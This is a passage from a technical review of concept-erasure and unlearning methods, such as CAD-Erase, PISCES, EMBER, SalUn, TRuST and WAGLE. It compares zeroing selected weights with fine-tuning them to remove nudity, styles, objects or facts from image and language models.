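CAD-Erase leaves the fewest detections in total, but ConceptPrune does slightly better on the body parts that most people would want to remove. CAD-Erase left 13 of the 18 detections of male genitals, but only 6 of the 271 of female breasts. Its FID, measured against real photographs, is lower than the original model's, which is surprising for an edit that only deletes weights.

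Both zeroing methods did better than the closed-form edits on total nudity, though they did worse on objects. One likely reason is that UCE redirects particular words, and a prompt can lead to nudity without containing any of them. Zeroing feed-forward weights affects the image whatever the prompt's wording. CAD-Erase also did well against most adversarial prompts, which a later section covers.

For art styles, the measure was LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. A good edit should give a high LPIPS for the erased artist and a low one for the others. Averaged over five artists, CAD-Erase scored 0.245 on the target and 0.112 on the others, close to RECE's 0.240 and 0.099. UCE changed both less (0.198 and 0.075), and ESD changed both much more (0.401 and 0.303). These figures come from only 20 prompts per artist. LPIPS measures any visible change, so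 the style may remain even when the target's score is high.

### Newer image models

The comparison with the closed-form edits, UCE and RECE, changes on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where CAD-Erase erased the target less completely but preserved the other classes better. Average accuracy on the target was 5.96% after CAD-Erase, 2.52% after UCE and 0.70% after RECE. On the other classes, the original model averaged 80.96%, compared with 78.93% after CAD-Erase, 73.04% after UCE and 67.94% after RECE. Churches account for most of the target accuracy that remained after CAD-Erase. Accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to only 38.0%, compared with 23.2% after UCE and 6.8% after RECE.

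The same trade-off is sharper for nudity. The original model produced 761 nudity detections, CAD-Erase 277, UCE 304 and RECE 18. But RECE lowered the CLIP score from 31.58 to 29.32, while CAD-Erase kept it at 31.57. Nguyen and colleagues also tested CAD-Erase on two larger models, zeroing at most 0.03% of the parameters. Detections fell by 87% on Stable Diffusion XL with no change in CLIP score, and by 69% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the CLIP score fell from 32.08 to 30.63. They ran no other erasure method on these two models. CAD-Erase can therefore also reduce a concept in newer models, but its best result is the near-total erasure of objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

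### Different layers and different weights

All the CAD-Erase results for objects so far come from the feed-forward layers. Nguyen and colleagues report in an appendix that zeroing positive components in other parts of the network gave much worse results.

| Part of the network | Accuracy on target class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.82% | 71.19% |
| Self-attention | 5.28% | 58.02% |
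| Cross-attention | 25.40% | 42.33% |
| Residual connections | 18.96% | 20.87% |

Zeroing the cross-attention weights attributed to churches lowered accuracy on churches by 32 points and on everything else by 39. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights outside the feed-forward layers serve many concepts.

That explanation leaves out how the weights are edited. UCE and RECE change only cross-attention, and on the same model and classes they erase objects with almost no side effects. So concepts can be erased in cross-attention, but zeroing is a poor way to do it there. The formula for W suggests why. UCE can change every entry of a key or value matrix slightly, so that the output for one text changes while the outputs for others stay the same. Zeroing removes a weight's contribution to the output for every text, without adjusting other weights to compensate. *Empty SPACE* (2026) combines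 the two ideas by repeating a closed-form update of cross-attention to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

UCE is an imperfect comparison because it uses a different objective and its edits aren't restricted to the highest-scoring weights. Still, the contrast suggests that a failure of zeroing doesn't prove a layer is the wrong place to edit.

The other important appendix result concerns negative components. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied them by a fixed factor instead of zeroing the positive ones.

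| Edit | Accuracy on target class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative components × 1.5 | 78.26% | 78.26% |
| Negative components × 2 | 3.46% | 70.64% |
| Negative components × 3 | 0.16% | 35.79% |
| Positive components × 0 | 1.58% | 70.42% |

Doubling the negative components works about as well as zeroing the positive ones. This is plausible under the straight-line estimate, because zeroing a weight w changes it by −w and doubling it changes it by +w, so the two edits should have effects of equal size and opposite sign. A factor of 1.5 should then have half the effect of doubling, yet it changed accuracy on the target by at most 1 point in every class. The paper doesn't explain this. Classifier accuracy may have a sharp threshold, or the scaling in that run may not have worked as intended. Either way, a factor that works is hard to pick in advance, since 1.5 has almost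 no effect and 3 cuts accuracy on the other classes in half.

This result also weakens the claim that CAD-Erase has found where a concept is stored. Nguyen and colleagues propose that knowledge is localised in a small number of components, and that removing them erases one concept while leaving the rest unaffected. Their experiments show that changing a small set of weights can suppress an object, but so can changing other sets, including negative components in the model and positive ones in self-attention. They acknowledge that when the negative components suppress the object, the knowledge may still be present in the positive ones. The paper also doesn't report classifier accuracy after zeroing a random 0.1% of the weights. Random weights are unlikely to do as well, given the very different effects on target and other classes, but this control would show how much of the 7-point side effect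 comes from deleting any weights at all.

These experiments also do not show that zero is the best value for the chosen weights, because CAD-Erase sets each positive component to zero and tries no other value. Testing whether another value would erase more or harm less requires keeping the same weights and changing the edit. Work on language models provides some evidence of this kind.

### Removing features from language models

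In a language model, a single neuron in a feed-forward layer often responds to several unrelated topics, so zeroing it would damage all of them. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, avoid this by editing features inside the weights. Their method is called PISCES. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

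where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the row of weights through which that neuron writes to the rest of the model. PISCES passes each row vᵢ through a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the layer's outputs. This rewrites the row as a combination of features. To find the features for a concept, PISCES checks which words each feature makes more or less likely, and a person reviews the selection. It then changes those features in the rows where they are strong, converts the rows back and puts them into the model.

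PISCES sets each chosen feature to a negative multiple of its highest value across the rows, rather than to zero, so the edited row pushes the output away from the concept. Similarly, in the earlier toy model, removing the target completely required moving a weight past zero.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, among them Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two open models with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. They compared PISCES with two training methods. RMU fine-tunes a few layers so that the model's internal activations on the unwanted text become more like random vectors. ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. The researchers tried 100 settings for each method. A language model graded the answers to 50 open-ended questions per concept. For the last column below, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, leaving out the answers to the test questions.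 All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

| Model | Method | Questions on the concept | Questions on similar topics | MMLU | Concept after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
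| Llama 3.1 (8B) | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are too close to separate on the first three measures, since the 95% margins are about 3 points for the concept and 5 for similar topics. They differed after further training, which restored almost all of the knowledge RMU had suppressed and about two thirds of the original score under PISCES. On Gemma, PISCES also did less damage to similar topics. MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts, resisted further training there as well as PISCES did (52.1%) but kept only 38% of the score on similar topics.

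PISCES needed about a fifth of RMU's computation on Gemma and a tenth on Llama, not counting the large amount of computation used to train the sparse autoencoders. PISCES can erase only concepts that the autoencoder has captured as features. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which didn't.

PISCES looks weaker on a different test. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) repeated the comparison on eight concepts and added four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. They tuned every method for the multiple-choice test, and the figures below are plain accuracies.

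| Method | Gemma, open questions | Gemma, multiple choice | Llama, open questions | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 74.2% | 74.5% | 86.2% |
| PISCES | 6.5% | 60.5% | 5.3% | 51.5% |
| RMU | 8.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% | 25.2% |

After PISCES, the models rarely produce the right answer but can often still select it in a multiple-choice test. RMU, which trains the weights, reduces Llama's accuracy on that test to the level of guessing. It also lowers multiple-choice accuracy on similar topics to 74.8%, compared with 82.0% for PISCES and 87.2% for the original model. Whether PISCES erases concepts better therefore depends on the type of question, but it preserves multiple-choice accuracy on similar topics better in both models.

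Suslik and colleagues trace part of the remaining knowledge to the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word or piece of a word before its first layer. PISCES and RMU leave these untouched. Their own method, EMBER, expresses the embeddings of the relevant tokens as sums of shared directions, picks out the directions that belong mainly to the concept, and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ × (the part along the concept's directions)

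Setting δ = 1 removes the concept's part exactly. Here too, going past zero with a larger δ often erases more. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Adding it to PISCES lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 60.5% to 37.0% on Gemma and from 51.5% to 33.5% on Llama. EMBER also made erasure harder to undo. Further training brought Llama's accuracy back to 70% after RMU alone, but only to 47% after RMU with EMBER.

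To test whether the form of the edit matters, Suslik and colleagues applied two cruder edits to the same tokens. One replaced each embedding with the average over the vocabulary, much as ablation would, and the other added random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits. Across 18 concepts, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 84.4% to 45.8% with EMBER alone, to 69.6% with the average and to 76.9% with noise. Accuracy on similar topics was slightly lower with EMBER, at 85.4%, than with the average (88.4%) or noise (90.6%). The erasure therefore depended heavily on how the tokens were edited, as well as on which tokens were chosen.

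EMBER's side effects fall mostly on words closely tied to the erased concept. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after EMBER erased Harry Potter from it. When EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model's response to a request for a romantic film ended in a repetitive loop.

### Zeroing a neuron only some of the time

Researchers can also change neurons' activations while the model runs, leaving the weights alone. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025) found that a neuron's activations for a given concept cluster around a typical value, and that the clusters for different concepts often overlap only a little. They therefore zero a neuron only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's mean for the target concept. Their concepts are categories in a classification task, such as sports news, so the tests measure whether the model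 can still name the category, not what it knows about it.

In GPT-2, they applied this to half the neurons in one late layer, using encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Zeroing the neurons completely lowered accuracy on the target category by 81 points and on the others by 15. Zeroing them only within the range lowered the target by 78 points and the others by 1.5. The edits were much less selective in Llama 3.2, with 30% of the neurons. On news articles, both cut accuracy on the target by about 93 points, but the others fell by 48 points with the limited range and by 66 with full zeroing. Limiting the range did less harm to general ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to 8.0, compared with 12.8 under full zeroing.

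Haider and colleagues also tried dampening, which multiplies an activation by 0.5 instead of 0. For one of the 14 article categories, halving whole neurons in Llama lowered accuracy by 97 points on the target category and 41 points on the others. Full zeroing on the same dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 99 and 91 points, respectively. Halving raised perplexity by about 3 to 4 points, compared with 5 for zeroing. Zeroing was thus a stronger edit than the task required. Replacing activations with their average on ordinary text raised perplexity more than either method, by 7 to 9 points.

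Their best results came from combining dampening with the range. This version multiplies each activation within the range by a factor that grows from 0, when the activation is exactly typical of the concept, to at most 0.5 near the edge. Activations outside the range are unchanged. Perplexity rose by only 0.4 to 0.6, and accuracy on the other categories usually fell by less than 30 points.

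## Experiments that erase a concept by fine-tuning selected parameters

In selective fine-tuning, the researcher chooses which weights may change, which loss to minimize, and which data the model should still handle well, but doesn't have to pick a factor for each component as in scaling and dampening. The results of most papers on the subject suggest that the loss and the data matter at least as much as the choice of weights, which the papers present as their main contribution.

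### SalUn: a mask computed once

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies a saliency mask to image generators. It computes the mask from the gradients of the ordinary denoising loss on images of the unwanted concept. The threshold is usually the median gradient size, so half of the weights can change, whereas CAD-Erase zeroes about one in a thousand. SalUn computes the mask on the original model and keeps it fixed throughout training.

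Training then lowers

average of ‖Φ(xₜ, c′, t) − Φ(xₜ, c, t)‖² + β·(denoising loss on data to keep)

where c is the unwanted concept, c′ is some other concept, and β sets the weight of the preservation loss. The first term pushes the model to treat a prompt for c as if it were a prompt for c′. It has the same form as J_erase, which Nguyen and colleagues use only to rank weights before zeroing them. In SalUn, however, the gradient that selects the weights comes from the denoising loss, while the gradient that changes them comes from the formula above. The mask may therefore leave out weights that would lower the training loss quickly.

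On the ten ImageNette classes, a ResNet-50 recognised the target in 0.2% of the images after SalUn, 0.6% after ESD and 57% after Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method. FID on the other classes averaged 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. SalUn's FID advantage over ESD is modest, since its FID was lower for only six of the ten targets. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the classifier still recognised the other nine classes, so their results can't be compared directly with the 7-point drop under CAD-Erase.

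They also erased airplanes from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. This model is small enough to retrain from scratch without the airplanes, and the retrained model serves as the standard for ideal erasure. Retraining took 80,000 steps and gave an FID of 11.69. SalUn took 1,000 steps and reached 11.21, while ESD's FID was worse, at 17.37.

These results are for the whole method, of which the mask is only one part. To isolate the mask's effect, Fan and colleagues trained image classifiers to forget a random tenth of their training pictures, with and without it, and compared each result with a retrained classifier on four measures. The average gap was 7.15 points without the mask and 1.15 with it. Nearly all of this improvement is in membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a picture was in the training data. The retrained classifier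 scored 12.88 on this measure, compared with 37.36 for unmasked training and 14.39 for masked training. The gap in accuracy on the forgotten pictures was about 2.4 points with or without the mask. When training used plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forgotten pictures, the mask made almost no difference on average (4.06 against 4.12).

For image generation, the evidence about the mask is mostly visual. In sample pictures from the airplane experiment, a random mask produced noise in place of airplanes and worse pictures of other classes. Mask size also mattered. With 90% of the weights free to change, the model stopped generating airplanes but generated other things less well, and with 10% free it still generated airplanes.

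Fan and colleagues also tried a version with no mask that adds a penalty to the loss for the total absolute change in the weights. After each step, the program moves every weight back toward its original value by a fixed amount, and resets any weight that has changed by less than that amount. Which weights stay unchanged is therefore determined during training. On the task of forgetting a tenth of the pictures, this version had an average gap of 2.19, worse than the fixed mask but much better than training with neither a mask nor a penalty.

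### TRuST: a mask that moves

Mansi and colleagues argue that a fixed mask soon goes out of date. When they recomputed SalUn's mask during training, the number of weights above the threshold changed after every step. Their method, TRuST (Targeted Robust Selective fine-Tuning), therefore builds a new mask for each step.

A small example shows how a moving mask could help. Suppose training minimizes J = 4a² + b², both weights start at 1, and the mask has room for one weight. The gradients are 8 for a and 2 for b, so the mask selects a. Once training has lowered a to 0.2, its gradient is 1.6, while that of b is still 2. A fixed mask keeps training a and can't bring J below 1, whereas a moving mask switches to b and can bring J to 0. But with a moving mask, training may change more weights in total than the mask holds at any one step.

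TRuST uses a different score from SalUn. At each step, the program generates images from a prompt for the unwanted concept and computes the CLIP score between image and prompt. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to every weight in the query, key and value matrices of cross-attention. The score therefore reflects finished pictures, whereas SalUn's denoising loss concerns predictions at single time steps. A weight enters the mask if the absolute size of its gradient exceeds

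γ = μ + ξ·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those sizes and ξ is normally 2. Mansi and colleagues call the selected weights concept neurons. They tested three values of ξ, and measured accuracy as the average of how often the target disappeared and how often other concepts remained.

| ξ | Concept neurons | Average accuracy | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 93.4% | 70 |
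| 2 | 15 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 300 |

A larger mask erased the concept faster but less accurately. The average doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy at ξ = 1 came from incomplete erasure or from damage to other concepts. The smallest mask also succeeded, though it needed almost three times as many steps as the middle one. In SalUn, by contrast, a mask of 10% of the weights failed, possibly because SalUn trained for a set number of steps or because its mask could not change.

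The counts are puzzlingly small. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as a single parameter, and the cross-attention matrices contain millions of parameters. If the gradient sizes followed a bell curve with the negative half folded over, about 4.5% of the weights would exceed the threshold at ξ = 2, far more than 15. The counts may refer to larger units, such as attention heads, whose average gradients the paper also plots, so it is unclear how TRuST's masks compare in size with the sets of weights that CAD-Erase zeroes.

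### Two ways to weaken the selected weights

TRuST comes with two alternative losses. The Concept Influence Penalty, or CIP, is

β·(number of concept neurons) + preservation loss

with β = 0.001. It aims to leave no weight with a strong influence on the concept. The preservation loss is the ordinary denoising loss on images of other things.

As printed, the first term of CIP cannot train the model. A small change to a weight almost never changes how many weights exceed the threshold, so the gradient of the count is zero nearly everywhere. Only the preservation loss would change the weights, and it would probably not erase the concept. Yet Mansi and colleagues report that CIP erased dogs even when they removed the preservation loss, so their program must get a gradient another way.

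A standard solution is to replace the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve. The count depends on gradients, so differentiating a smooth version of it would require second derivatives, which use a lot of memory. CSR, the other loss, uses second derivatives, and its memory use peaked at 50 GB, compared with 13.6 GB for CIP. CIP's lower peak makes it less likely that CIP uses a smooth count, but doesn't rule it out. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how CIP gets its gradient, so other researchers could not reproduce CIP from the text alone.

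CSR stands for Concept Sensitivity Reduction:

β·log|∂Φ(zₜ, c, t)/∂w| + preservation loss

Here zₜ is the noisy latent. The derivative measures how much the predicted noise for the unwanted concept changes when a weight changes slightly. Training reduces this derivative, but its values are around 10⁻¹¹, too small to train on directly. Taking the logarithm solves this, because halving the derivative lowers its logarithm by 0.69 whatever its size.

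The CSR formula has weaknesses too. The logarithm in the first term has no minimum, so that term never indicates when to stop. Low sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. If the concept's strength were T = 3 + (w − 1)², the slope at w = 1 would be zero, but T would still be 3. The case for CSR therefore depends more on the pictures it produces than on the formula.

Mansi and colleagues describe CIP as the harder form of erasure and CSR as the softer one, which better preserves the parts of a combined concept. But in their appendix, they call CSR "draconian" and CIP "indulgent", based on a nudity experiment. They measured TIFA, which uses automated question answering to check whether a picture shows what its prompt describes. On prompts containing the erased concept, TIFA was 0.31 after CSR and 0.46 after CIP. Which loss is harsher may depend on the concept.

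Both losses can target a combination of harmless concepts, such as a child drinking alcohol, while the preservation loss protects the individual concepts. After CSR erased one such combination, the CLIP score on prompts for it fell from 31.3 to 19.3, while the score on other prompts fell by less than 1 point. This would be difficult to do by zeroing if the combination and its parts share weights. Mansi and colleagues found that "cat" and "cat on a table" share seven concept neurons.

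### A mask alone does not prevent side effects

The main comparison was on erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the change in FID from the original model, along with CLIP score and TIFA on ordinary prompts.

| Method | Change in FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.3 | 0.813 |
| TRuST with CIP | 0.016 | 30.95 | 0.808 |
| TRuST with CSR | 0.030 | 30.43 | 0.811 |
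| UCE | 1.28 | 30.2 | 0.805 |
| ESD | 1.47 | 30.7 | 0.805 |
| SalUn | 27.31 | 26.2 | 0.735 |

SalUn did by far the most damage, even though it uses a saliency mask and a preservation loss, while ESD, which uses neither, raised FID by only 1.47. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a mask keeps an edit from spreading.

The preservation data may explain much of SalUn's result. In their nudity experiment, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The clothed images were both the replacement for nudity and the only preservation data. Nothing in the loss protected landscapes, animals or food. TRuST's preservation set came from COCO, which also supplied the test material for ordinary images. The paper describes the set as 350 captioned photographs covering 80 everyday concepts in one passage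 and as 1,000 photographs in another. TRuST's preservation data was therefore much closer to the test material than SalUn's was. Mansi and colleagues did not run SalUn with TRuST's preservation set, so the 27-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of a better mask.

The FID changes for the two versions of TRuST are too small to rank them. In later tests on nudity, the same paper reports a change of 0.005 for both CIP and CSR, and of 0.095 for another edited model. The changes were larger on other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, FID changed by 4.79 with CIP and 3.24 with CSR. On SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, the changes were 3.10 and 1.11.

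Mansi and colleagues also erased "dog" with CIP alone, keeping the moving mask but dropping the preservation loss, which separates the effects of the two more directly. Pictures of cats deteriorated too, while mountains and rocks looked the same. The paper shows only one sample picture for each prompt, but the pattern is consistent with overlap between related concepts. If dogs and cats share weights, a mask for dogs will contain some of the weights for cats, and only the preservation loss can keep training from damaging them. The paper also describes a test that zeroed the concept neurons instead of training them, which the next section covers.

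A preservation set can protect concepts that it doesn't contain. Mansi and colleagues divided their 80 everyday concepts into two halves and used only one in the preservation loss. After 50 steps of CIP, the CLIP score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.310 to 0.305 for the half included in the loss and from 0.309 to 0.307 for the half left out. But all 80 concepts come from the same collection, and the test didn't focus on concepts closely related to the target, which were the ones damaged in the experiment with cats and dogs.

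Erasing a style can also make the model worse at producing other things the prompt asks for in the same picture. In another test, Mansi and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ten steps of CIP, then used 300 prompts that asked for various objects in that style. The style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183, and the object score fell from 0.933 to 0.817. They traced much of the drop in the object score to flowers, trees and other natural subjects that are common in Van Gogh's paintings.

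As the number of target concepts increased, erasure weakened before the preservation of other concepts did. When Mansi and colleagues erased ten harmful concepts from one model, the targets disappeared 90.6% of the time and other concepts remained 97.2% of the time.

### What a moving mask costs

TRuST needs far fewer training steps than SalUn, but each step takes longer because it includes generating images and building a new mask. To examine the effect of updating the mask during training, Mansi and colleagues also tested SalUn++, a version of SalUn that recomputes its mask at every step but still bases it on predicted noise. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

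| Method | Steps | Images | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1,000 | 540 | 2.5 | 9 |
| SalUn | 1,300 | 800 | 2 | 6 |
| SalUn++ | 900 | 800 | 6 | 24 |
| TRuST with CIP | 100 | 350 | 0.72 | 26 |
| TRuST with CSR | 60 | 350 | 0.25 | 15 |

SalUn++, which gives SalUn a moving mask, needed 31% fewer steps than SalUn, but each step took about four times as long, so the total time tripled. It also did less damage to other concepts than SalUn, though still considerably more than TRuST. A moving mask therefore seems to reduce side effects, but it does not explain TRuST's speed.

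Mansi and colleagues conclude that both the moving mask and the CLIP-based score are necessary. Their experiments don't establish this, because TRuST differs from SalUn++ in its loss and preservation data as well as its score. To separate these factors, one could run TRuST with a fixed mask or train with SalUn's loss and TRuST's mask, but the paper reports neither experiment.

The times in the table are also uncertain. An appendix gives 16 seconds per step for CSR and 23 for CIP, which roughly matches the totals above. But it also reports that the experiments took 2 to 3 hours with CSR and 3 to 4 hours with CIP, and it does not explain the difference. If the longer times are for training alone, TRuST is no faster than SalUn. Even at 15 minutes, CSR takes about 14 times as long as the 66 seconds that Nguyen and colleagues report for CAD-Erase, though the two teams may have used different hardware.

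### Masks in language models

Researchers have tested masks more systematically in language models, where papers more often train the same model with the same loss with and without a mask. In WAGLE, Jia and colleagues select weights using the score described earlier, which combines gradients on the text to forget and the text to keep. They train the selected weights with one of three existing losses. GradDiff makes the unwanted answers less likely while continuing ordinary training on the text to keep. NPO treats the unwanted answers as the rejected examples in preference training, and PO teaches the model to give replies such as "I don't know".

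An experiment on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, compared training only the weights selected by WAGLE's mask, training only those selected by a random mask, and training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The scores for forgetting and retained ability are each averages of several measures, and higher is better. The original model scored 0.24 on forgetting and 0.90 on retained ability.

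| Loss | Forgetting, all weights | Forgetting, random mask | Forgetting, WAGLE | Retained, all weights | Retained, random mask | Retained, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| PO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

For any one loss, the choice of which weights to fine-tune (the mask) changed forgetting by at most 0.04, while switching the loss from GradDiff to NPO raised forgetting by more than 0.4. The mask mattered more for retained ability, but only under NPO, the most aggressive of the three losses. Under NPO, retained ability was 0.62 with WAGLE's mask and 0.42 with a random mask. With a gentler loss, a random mask did almost as well as WAGLE on both measures.

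When Jia and colleagues used a mask that let GradDiff train only the weights with the largest absolute values, it produced almost no forgetting (0.25). This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a weight's size affects the predicted result of zeroing it but not of taking a gradient step.

WAGLE's benefit looks larger on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Training all weights with GradDiff lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.2% to 44.6%. Training only the weights WAGLE selects kept it at 55.3% and reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly more. However, Jia and colleagues give no result for a random mask on this benchmark, so some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

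*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) selects neurons in the feed-forward layers. To score each neuron, it raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the normal activation. This reduces the straight-line error. In the earlier example with J = w², averaging over four equal steps predicts a fall of 5 instead of 8, and more steps bring the estimate closer to the true value of 4. A neuron enters the mask if its score exceeds a set fraction of the highest score in its layer.

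SIMU's printed formula uses the gradient of a loss that falls as the answer to be forgotten becomes more likely. It therefore gives high scores to neurons that make that answer less likely, so the formula may be misprinted. The mask stays fixed during training, and training also changes the attention layers, which have no mask.

Agarwal and colleagues trained with GradDiff and compared SIMU with unmasked training, using the same kind of optimiser for both. This optimiser uses estimates of curvature as well as gradients. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on TOFU for authors the model should forget and for authors it should remember.

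| Model | Training | Authors to forget | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 85.25% | 85.75% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Ordinary gradients, no mask | 72.75% | 76.50% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | With curvature, no mask | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | With curvature, SIMU | 20.00% | 78.00% |
| OLMo (1B) | None | 77.50% | 78.75% |
| OLMo (1B) | Ordinary gradients, no mask | 26.50% | 63.00% |
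| OLMo (1B) | With curvature, no mask | 22.75% | 78.00% |
| OLMo (1B) | With curvature, SIMU | 10.25% | 75.50% |

The mask preserved more knowledge but erased less in Llama, and erased more but preserved slightly less in OLMo, so SIMU did not improve both measures in either model on this benchmark. Changing the optimiser affected forgetting in Llama much more than the mask did, lowering the score by 62.5 points. SIMU did better on LUME, a benchmark that includes invented personal details and real documents. Llama lost all of the unwanted knowledge on LUME with or without the mask, but it scored 71.5% on the knowledge to keep with the mask and 62.1% without it.

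MemFlex, from Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, chooses whole modules instead of single weights or neurons. To find them, the program replaces the correct answers with random ones and computes the gradient, repeating this five times and averaging the results. It does this separately for the questions to forget and the questions to keep. A module qualifies if its gradient for forgetting is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from its gradient for keeping:

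cos(G_forget, G_keep) < μ and ‖G_forget‖ > σ

where μ and σ are thresholds that the researchers set. The first condition excludes modules where training to forget would probably disturb the knowledge to keep, however important they are for forgetting.

Tian and colleagues tested this on invented authors, aiming to erase private details such as addresses while keeping public facts such as awards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with gradient ascent on the private details and ordinary training on the data to keep. Without MemFlex's parameter selection, this training erased 90.4% of the private details and kept 66.0% of the public facts. With it, those figures were 83.0% and 81.8%. On copyrighted books, both versions erased practically everything they should have, and the selection raised the share of permitted knowledge kept from 63.6% to 80.2%. MemFlex also reduced training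 time per step by about 12%.

Changing the preservation data had a much larger effect than choosing which modules to train. When Tian and colleagues trained all modules and replaced the public facts about authors in the preservation data with text from other domains, the share of public facts the model kept fell from 66.0% to 2.4%.

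## Comparisons of zeroing and fine-tuning on the same components

Experiments so far compare zeroing some weights with training different ones, or compare two ways of training. The closest to a direct comparison is a short experiment in which Mansi and colleagues zeroed the neurons that TRuST would fine-tune. They ran it to show that fine-tuning is needed.

### Zeroing TRuST's concept neurons

TRuST's CLIP-based score identified 23 concept neurons for Van Gogh's style and 14 for dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Zeroing the Van Gogh neurons removed the style but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. The model still drew dogs after the dog neurons were zeroed. Elsewhere in the paper, training with a moving mask erased both concepts.

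Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also serve other concepts, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network. They conclude that one has to keep selecting new neurons during an edit. This conclusion may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

The paper shows the zeroing results only in sample images, without a classifier score or FID. It reports a score for fine-tuning on Van Gogh, but for dogs it shows only sample images. Those come from the run without a preservation loss, which also damaged images of cats. Both zeroing and fine-tuning therefore harmed other concepts when nothing protected those concepts.

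The choice of neurons also put zeroing at a disadvantage. All of them are in cross-attention, where Nguyen and colleagues found that zeroing erased objects least well. TRuST selects neurons by the size of their gradient, which suits a gradient step better than zeroing. Because the score ignores signs, some of the 14 neurons for dogs may be negative components, which strengthen the concept when zeroed.

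The interpretation of this result also depends on what counts as a concept neuron, which is uncertain. Mansi and colleagues describe the test as zeroing the neurons' activations, but a single parameter has no activation. If the neurons are parameters, 14 is very few, since CAD-Erase zeroes on the order of 100,000 weights to remove an object. If they are attention heads or whole channels, zeroing 23 of them is a coarse edit, and damage to other pictures is unsurprising.

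Finally, zeroing and fine-tuning didn't change the same set of neurons. With 15 neurons per mask and 110 training steps, as at TRuST's standard threshold, fine-tuning could have changed up to 1,650 different neurons. The paper doesn't report the actual number, which is probably much smaller because successive masks are likely to overlap. The dog concept may have survived zeroing because 14 neurons were too few. Fine-tuning only those 14, with a fixed mask, would show whether the kind of edit made the difference.

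### What to hold equal

A fair comparison applies both edits to the same fixed list of components. No ranking is neutral, since ranking by gradient size favours fine-tuning and ranking by w·g favours zeroing, so the best solution is to run both edits on both lists. If fine-tuning uses a moving mask, which changes the selected components during training, zeroing can also update its selection by zeroing a few components, recomputing the scores and zeroing a few more, up to the same total.

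The score that ranks the components should also come from the loss that training lowers, computed on the same prompts and images. Both edits need access to the preservation data. Training can use it in the loss, and zeroing can use it to decide which components to spare and how many to remove.

"Zeroing" also needs a precise definition. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation in a language model, including the kind of component, the value that replaces its activation and the text positions where it is replaced. The replacement value can matter a great deal. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studies small sets of connections that should perform a task while the rest of the network receives signals from a corrupted prompt. When average signals replaced the corrupted ones, the sets for one task scored 0 in two language models and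 0.92 in a third. Those tests disable most of the network, so the replacement value should matter less when only a few components are edited.

### Curves and single points

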